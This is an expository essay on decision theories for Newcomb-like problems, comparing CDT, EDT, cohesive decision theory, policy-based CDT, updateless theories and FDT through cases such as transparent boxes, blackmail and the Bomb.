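If a CDT agent would have kept her money by following a different theory, an obvious candidate for that theory is that she should do whatever she would earlier have bound herself to do. Someone who always chose this way would not need contracts, bonds or other means of binding herself. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed several versions of this idea, which differ on why and when she should choose this way.

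### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

CDT and EDT agents do badly in Newcomb's problem when they can see what is in each box before choosing. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds $1 million or nothing. They can take either the large box alone or both boxes.

Suppose the predictor fills the large box if he expects the chooser to take it alone. A contrary chooser could take both boxes on seeing the large one full and only the large one on seeing it empty, which would make every prediction false. Meacham excludes such people from the game. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) instead has the predictor forecast only what the chooser would do on seeing the large box full. He fills it if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind in that case. He can then be right about anyone, including the contrary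 chooser.

If he is 99 percent accurate, her four possible policies have these average payoffs:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whether they see that the large box is full or empty, because they already know what it holds and taking the small box adds $1,000. They average $11,000. Before the prediction, either agent would bind herself to leaving the $1,000 behind if the large box is full, because this would raise her average payoff by $979,010.

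### Resolutions and initial beliefs

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990) depends on a plan that the agent has actually adopted. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and later makes her choices fit it, even if she would choose differently were the problem just beginning. Strotz's sophisticated planner instead predicts what she will want later and adjusts her plan to fit. So if a resolute agent decided before the prediction to leave the $1,000 beside a full box, she leaves it. But if she first hears of the boxes when she is looking at them, she has no plan to keep, and resolute choice gives her no reason to leave the money.

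Meacham's cohesive decision theory does not require an earlier resolution. The agent asks which strategy was best by her initial beliefs and values, and then does what that strategy prescribes for her present situation. The value of a strategy S is

$$C(S) = \sum_w P_0(w : S)\,u_0(w)$$

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, u₀ is her initial utility function, and P₀(w : S) is the initial probability of w if she follows S. This probability can be evidential or causal. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and her current beliefs are part of the problem. She therefore uses what she has learned to work out which problem she faces, but not to judge which strategy is best.

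With evidential probabilities, Meacham confirms that she takes only the large box when she sees it full. With causal probabilities, the verdict should depend on when the predictor made his prediction. She takes only the large box if he examined her when she was an adult, but both boxes if he finished before she was born.

The theory can also give bad advice to people who will not follow all of it. In Meacham's example, an alcoholic's best strategy is to go to the bar and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though he will probably drink once he is there.

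### The decision as a cause of the prediction

An ordinary causal diagram of Newcomb's problem includes the act and the prediction but leaves out the decision that produces the act. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, adds the decision and supposes that it came early enough to influence the predictor. The decision is then a common cause of the prediction and the act. Deciding to take only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it, so even a causal decision theorist should decide that way.

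Spohn compares two stories about smoking. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Someone who has the desire gains nothing by abstaining. In the second, the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke. Most causalists treat Newcomb's problem like the first story, but Spohn treats it like the second.

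Spohn's argument requires the chooser to have decided before the prediction, even if she had never heard of the boxes. He replies that people can be committed without knowing it, just as they believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. This part is harder to defend when the boxes are transparent. If the chooser had somehow settled in advance what to do on seeing a full box, his argument supports taking it alone. But if she decides only after looking, her decision cannot have influenced what she sees, and she should take both.

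Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reaches a similar view without claiming that the chooser has already decided. Under Barnett's policy-based CDT, she evaluates an act by the causal effects of being the kind of agent who does it:

$$U(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(\text{policy}=a))\,u(o)$$

Here o ranges over the outcomes, and "policy = a" means that she is an agent who does a in this problem. Barnett identifies her policy with the earliest physical system that implements her way of deciding. For an artificial agent this is its original source code, and for a human it is some collection of neurons. The predictor examined that system or something it influenced, so her policy is a cause of his prediction.

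This changes the verdict on Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher relies on the trading agent's original code. Barnett counts that code as the agent's policy, so the agent evaluates committing to refuse as if this choice also determined the code the researcher read. The agent therefore commits to refusing, and the researcher doesn't blackmail it.

Policy-based CDT also allows for an agent's past mistakes. In one of Barnett's examples, a gym membership is worth $550 and costs $600, or $500 for people who preregistered last year. The agent cannot remember whether she did. The best complete plan was to preregister and then join, but she shouldn't decide now as if she were certain she had preregistered. Barnett has her compare only policies that differ in her present act. If p is her probability of having preregistered, joining is worth $100p − $50, so she joins only if p is at least one half.

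Barnett also needs a rule that the agent should set aside anything she observed between forming her policy and acting. An agent who considers different policies but takes it as given that the large box is full will still want the extra $1,000. If she follows the rule, she takes only the full box.

### Separating the policy from the observation

MacDermott and colleagues show that choosing a policy and setting aside observations are separate changes. Like Mishra and colleagues' graphs for games, their mechanised causal graphs have separate nodes for the chooser's decision, D, and her decision rule, D̃. Arrows run from this rule to her decision and to the predictor's way of making his prediction. The prediction determines what is in the large box, and she then observes the contents.

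A CDT agent who has observed o evaluates a decision d by

$$E[U \mid do(D=d),\,O=o]$$

which is the expected utility of setting her decision to d, given what she has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if the agent evaluates her whole rule without using the observation. For updateless CDT the formula is

$$E[U \mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$$

To work out what happens if she makes either change alone, let p be the probability she assigns, before looking, to the large box being full.

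| She intervenes on | Given that the box is full | Without using that fact |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision | One box: $1,000,000<br>Both: $1,001,000 | One box: $1,000,000p<br>Both: $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Her decision rule | One box: $1,000,000<br>Both: $1,001,000 | One box if full: $990,010<br>Always both: $11,000 |

She leaves the $1,000 only if she both chooses among rules and ignores what she saw. If she compares rules but holds the full box fixed, no rule can add to its contents. If she ignores what she saw but intervenes only on her decision, she faces Newcomb's original problem, where a CDT agent takes both boxes.

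Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) also stops focusing on the single decision and stops using the observation. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor also computes. If the procedure's output on seeing a full box were "take it alone", the predictor would probably have computed this and filled the box, but if it were "take both", he would probably have left the box empty. She therefore takes only the full box.

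MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as updateless CDT with a different notion of causation. The difference doesn't matter in the transparent boxes problem, but it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical code. In a physical causal graph, changing one agent's rule leaves the other's unchanged, whereas in a "logical" graph, changing what the code outputs changes both.

| Theory | Large box is full | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
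|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Defect |
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take it alone | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Take it alone | Cooperate |
| FDT | Take it alone | Cooperate |

Barnett thinks the twin case is underdescribed. If a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it, the writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy. Each agent should cooperate, because the shared policy causes both acts. If the professor only asks the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they independently write the same program, the two policies have separate physical origins, so neither agent has a causal reason to cooperate. An FDT agent would cooperate in both cases.

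### Supposing that a fixed procedure had a different output

To compare two acts, an FDT agent must suppose that her procedure outputs each in turn. But a fixed procedure has only one output for a given input, so at least one of these suppositions is logically impossible. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so, as Barnett points out, an agent could "prove" that the act she will not choose would have any payoff she likes.

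In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds that mathematicians reason this way in ordinary proofs, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. He also asks whether the agent, when she supposes that her procedure gives a different answer about these boxes, can still assume that it gives its actual answers to other problems. If she cannot, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

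Barnett says that Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap and think people generally reason well enough about such suppositions. He grants that causation also lacks an agreed analysis, and that this has not defeated CDT. But we can often find out what causes what by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what would follow from a change in a procedure's output.

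In the transparent boxes case, the chooser can avoid such suppositions by supposing instead that she has a different procedure, which is false but not contradictory. Both Barnett and Schwarz suggest something like this. This supposition leads to the same choice, so the objection counts against FDT but not against policy-based CDT. Giving up the logical notion is a drawback only for someone who thinks that agents with independently written but identical programs should cooperate.

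Schwarz also describes a case in which supposing a change to everyone's procedure leads to a worse life. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happier. One commenter replied that the story involves an endless line of ancestors and is inconsistent if they all choose alike. Schwarz answered that he means a version in which the father only probably chose the same way, so the man's existence involves no contradiction. Policy-based CDT avoids the result if father and son have physically separate policies.

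### Paying when there is nothing left to gain

A chooser who leaves $1,000 beside a full box gains nothing by leaving it. Schwarz shows the drawback of such a policy more vividly with a blackmail case. A man can keep a ruinous secret from becoming public by paying $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably but not perfectly, and the man knows he will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT he refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man can no longer avoid the blackmail, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

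Defenders of FDT reply that such situations are rare for people who refuse. In the transparent-box problem, out of 100 people who would take only the full box, 99 see a full box, and each of them gives up $1,000. Out of 100 who would take both, only one sees a full box, and that person gets the extra $1,000. Among people who see a full box, those who take both do better, but people disposed to take one do far better overall because their disposition makes the box more likely to be full. Schwarz accepts both comparisons, but he thinks a decision theory should give the best results in each problem, however the agent came to face it.

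Another commenter argued that the blackmailed man might be only a hypothetical version of himself, whose answer determines whether anyone blackmails the real one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real. The commenter's argument is stronger if the predictor runs simulations. Suppose a chooser who sees a full box thinks there is a probability s that she is the predictor's simulation, and she cares only about the real chooser's money. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth about $1 million. She should therefore take one box if s is above about one in a thousand. A CDT agent would have the same reason to take one box, because the reason is causal. It disappears if the predictor works from statistics or a brain scan.

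Barnett accepts that agents should sometimes pay for nothing. In one case, a psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1 million, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $5 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $5. Judged from before the toss, with a reliable predictor, being willing to pay is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) = 499{,}997.50$$

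dollars, and refusing is worth nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because they know how the coin landed. Barnett has the agent pay, but admits to having no compelling argument from this case alone. The support comes from Parfit's hitchhiker, who can reliably promise to pay only if he will disregard the fact that he has already reached town, though a causalist will again call this a useful disposition and not a reason to pay. A psychologist who kept tossing until he got tails would present a different problem, in which the agent should refuse.

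*Bomb*, a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, has much higher stakes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a revised version. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a live bomb, which she can see and which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, followed the rule of putting a bomb there if he expected her to take the right box on seeing one. He makes a mistake in one case in a trillion trillion.

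Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking the left box is almost certain to avoid the cleaning and carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. If burning to death is a trillion times as bad as the cleaning, that risk is as bad as a trillionth of a cleaning. So under FDT she takes the left box, even though she can see that it will kill her. Anyone who accepts the policy argument for the transparent boxes must either accept this too or explain why the argument doesn't apply to such cases. The policy was a good gamble because she was so unlikely to face the bomb, but that low probability doesn't help her once she has lost.

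### Which standpoint to choose from

The chooser's initial beliefs can also determine what she does in a situation she now understands perfectly. Suppose she might have met a demon like the one in Newcomb's Revenge, who puts $1 million in an opaque box for people who would take both *transparent* boxes from the ordinary predictor. If the demon is also 99 percent accurate, being disposed to take only one transparent box loses her $980,000 on average when she meets the demon, and gains her $979,010 on average when she meets the predictor.

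If she initially thought the demon was twice as likely as the predictor, her best strategy was to take both transparent boxes. Under the cohesive theory, she should therefore take both, even though she now knows she is facing the predictor. Under the same theory, someone who now knows the same things but initially thought the predictor was twice as likely as the demon should take only one.

Meacham considers three candidates for the initial beliefs: those the agent really had first, those she should have had with no evidence, and those an ideal person in her position would have started with. One might ask why any of these should govern her now. He replies that calling this unreasonable presupposes some other decision theory, and that we should instead judge the cohesive theory by whether its verdicts are intuitively correct. That is a fair answer to a general complaint, but it doesn't help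 with the two choosers above, because the theory's verdict seems wrong there.

Barnett objects that the relevant difference in Newcomb's problem is one of time, not evidence. The chooser must consider the causal effects of an earlier state of herself, and she can do so using her current beliefs, except for what she observed after her policy formed. This gives her a definite standpoint if she is a program with a known first version. For a person, it is much less clear which collection of neurons first implemented her way of deciding. Barnett concedes that the line between a part of someone's policy and a mere influence on it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

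### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz's underlying objection is that these theories address a different question from the one the chooser faces. In his post on binding, he accepts that a rational agent who bound herself earlier might end up taking only one box, but he thinks she cannot rationally *decide* to take only one. It is reasonable to ask which rule an engineer should build into an agent, but the answer does not settle what the agent should do when she sees a full box.

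An engineer might not need a new decision theory. Schwarz would instead build a CDT agent with different desires. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent who cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own. If her twin cooperates, their total is 6 if she cooperates and 5 if she defects. If her twin defects, the totals are 5 and 2, so she cooperates whatever her twin does. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission refuses blackmail. Such agents would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks situations like this practically never arise in worlds like ours.

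Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of problems paired with acts. If the chooser is free to take one box, she is equally free to have a policy that includes taking one box, and the predictor detected her policy. This shows that her choice settles what her policy is, but a causalist will deny that it *causes* the earlier state that the predictor examined. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether she controls that state by choosing an act it has already determined, or only finds out what it was. The causal graphs do not resolve this disagreement, because an analyst has to decide which node the agent controls before using them.

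*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes to avoid this dispute by treating FDT and similar theories as theories of commitment. It recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study what the general commitment covers and how people should get their later selves to act irrationally. Someone who has made the commitment takes only the full transparent box, and admits that taking both would be rational. In the bomb case, she also keeps the commitment out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that doing so is irrational.

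A commenter objected that this gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a better account on which we should simply do what is rational. The post's author replied that the framing could help people agree on practical questions first, and that one could also speak of two sides of rationality. But the author prefers a different view and thinks the reframing ultimately fails, because people who defend these choices cannot avoid questions about what is real.

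A causalist can accept much of the proposal, since committing before a prediction has good effects. But the post goes too far in calling the commitment good by definition, because extending it to predictors who have already made their predictions is a mistake by causal standards. The post treats such cases as negligible for humans, on the grounds that nobody has been predicting us closely enough for them to matter.

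The agent also has to be able to keep her commitment. The post compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early, and leaves open whether anyone could keep it when facing a live bomb. If she can keep it, she has bound herself by thought alone. Otherwise, a good predictor will foresee that she will take both boxes, so the large one will be empty.
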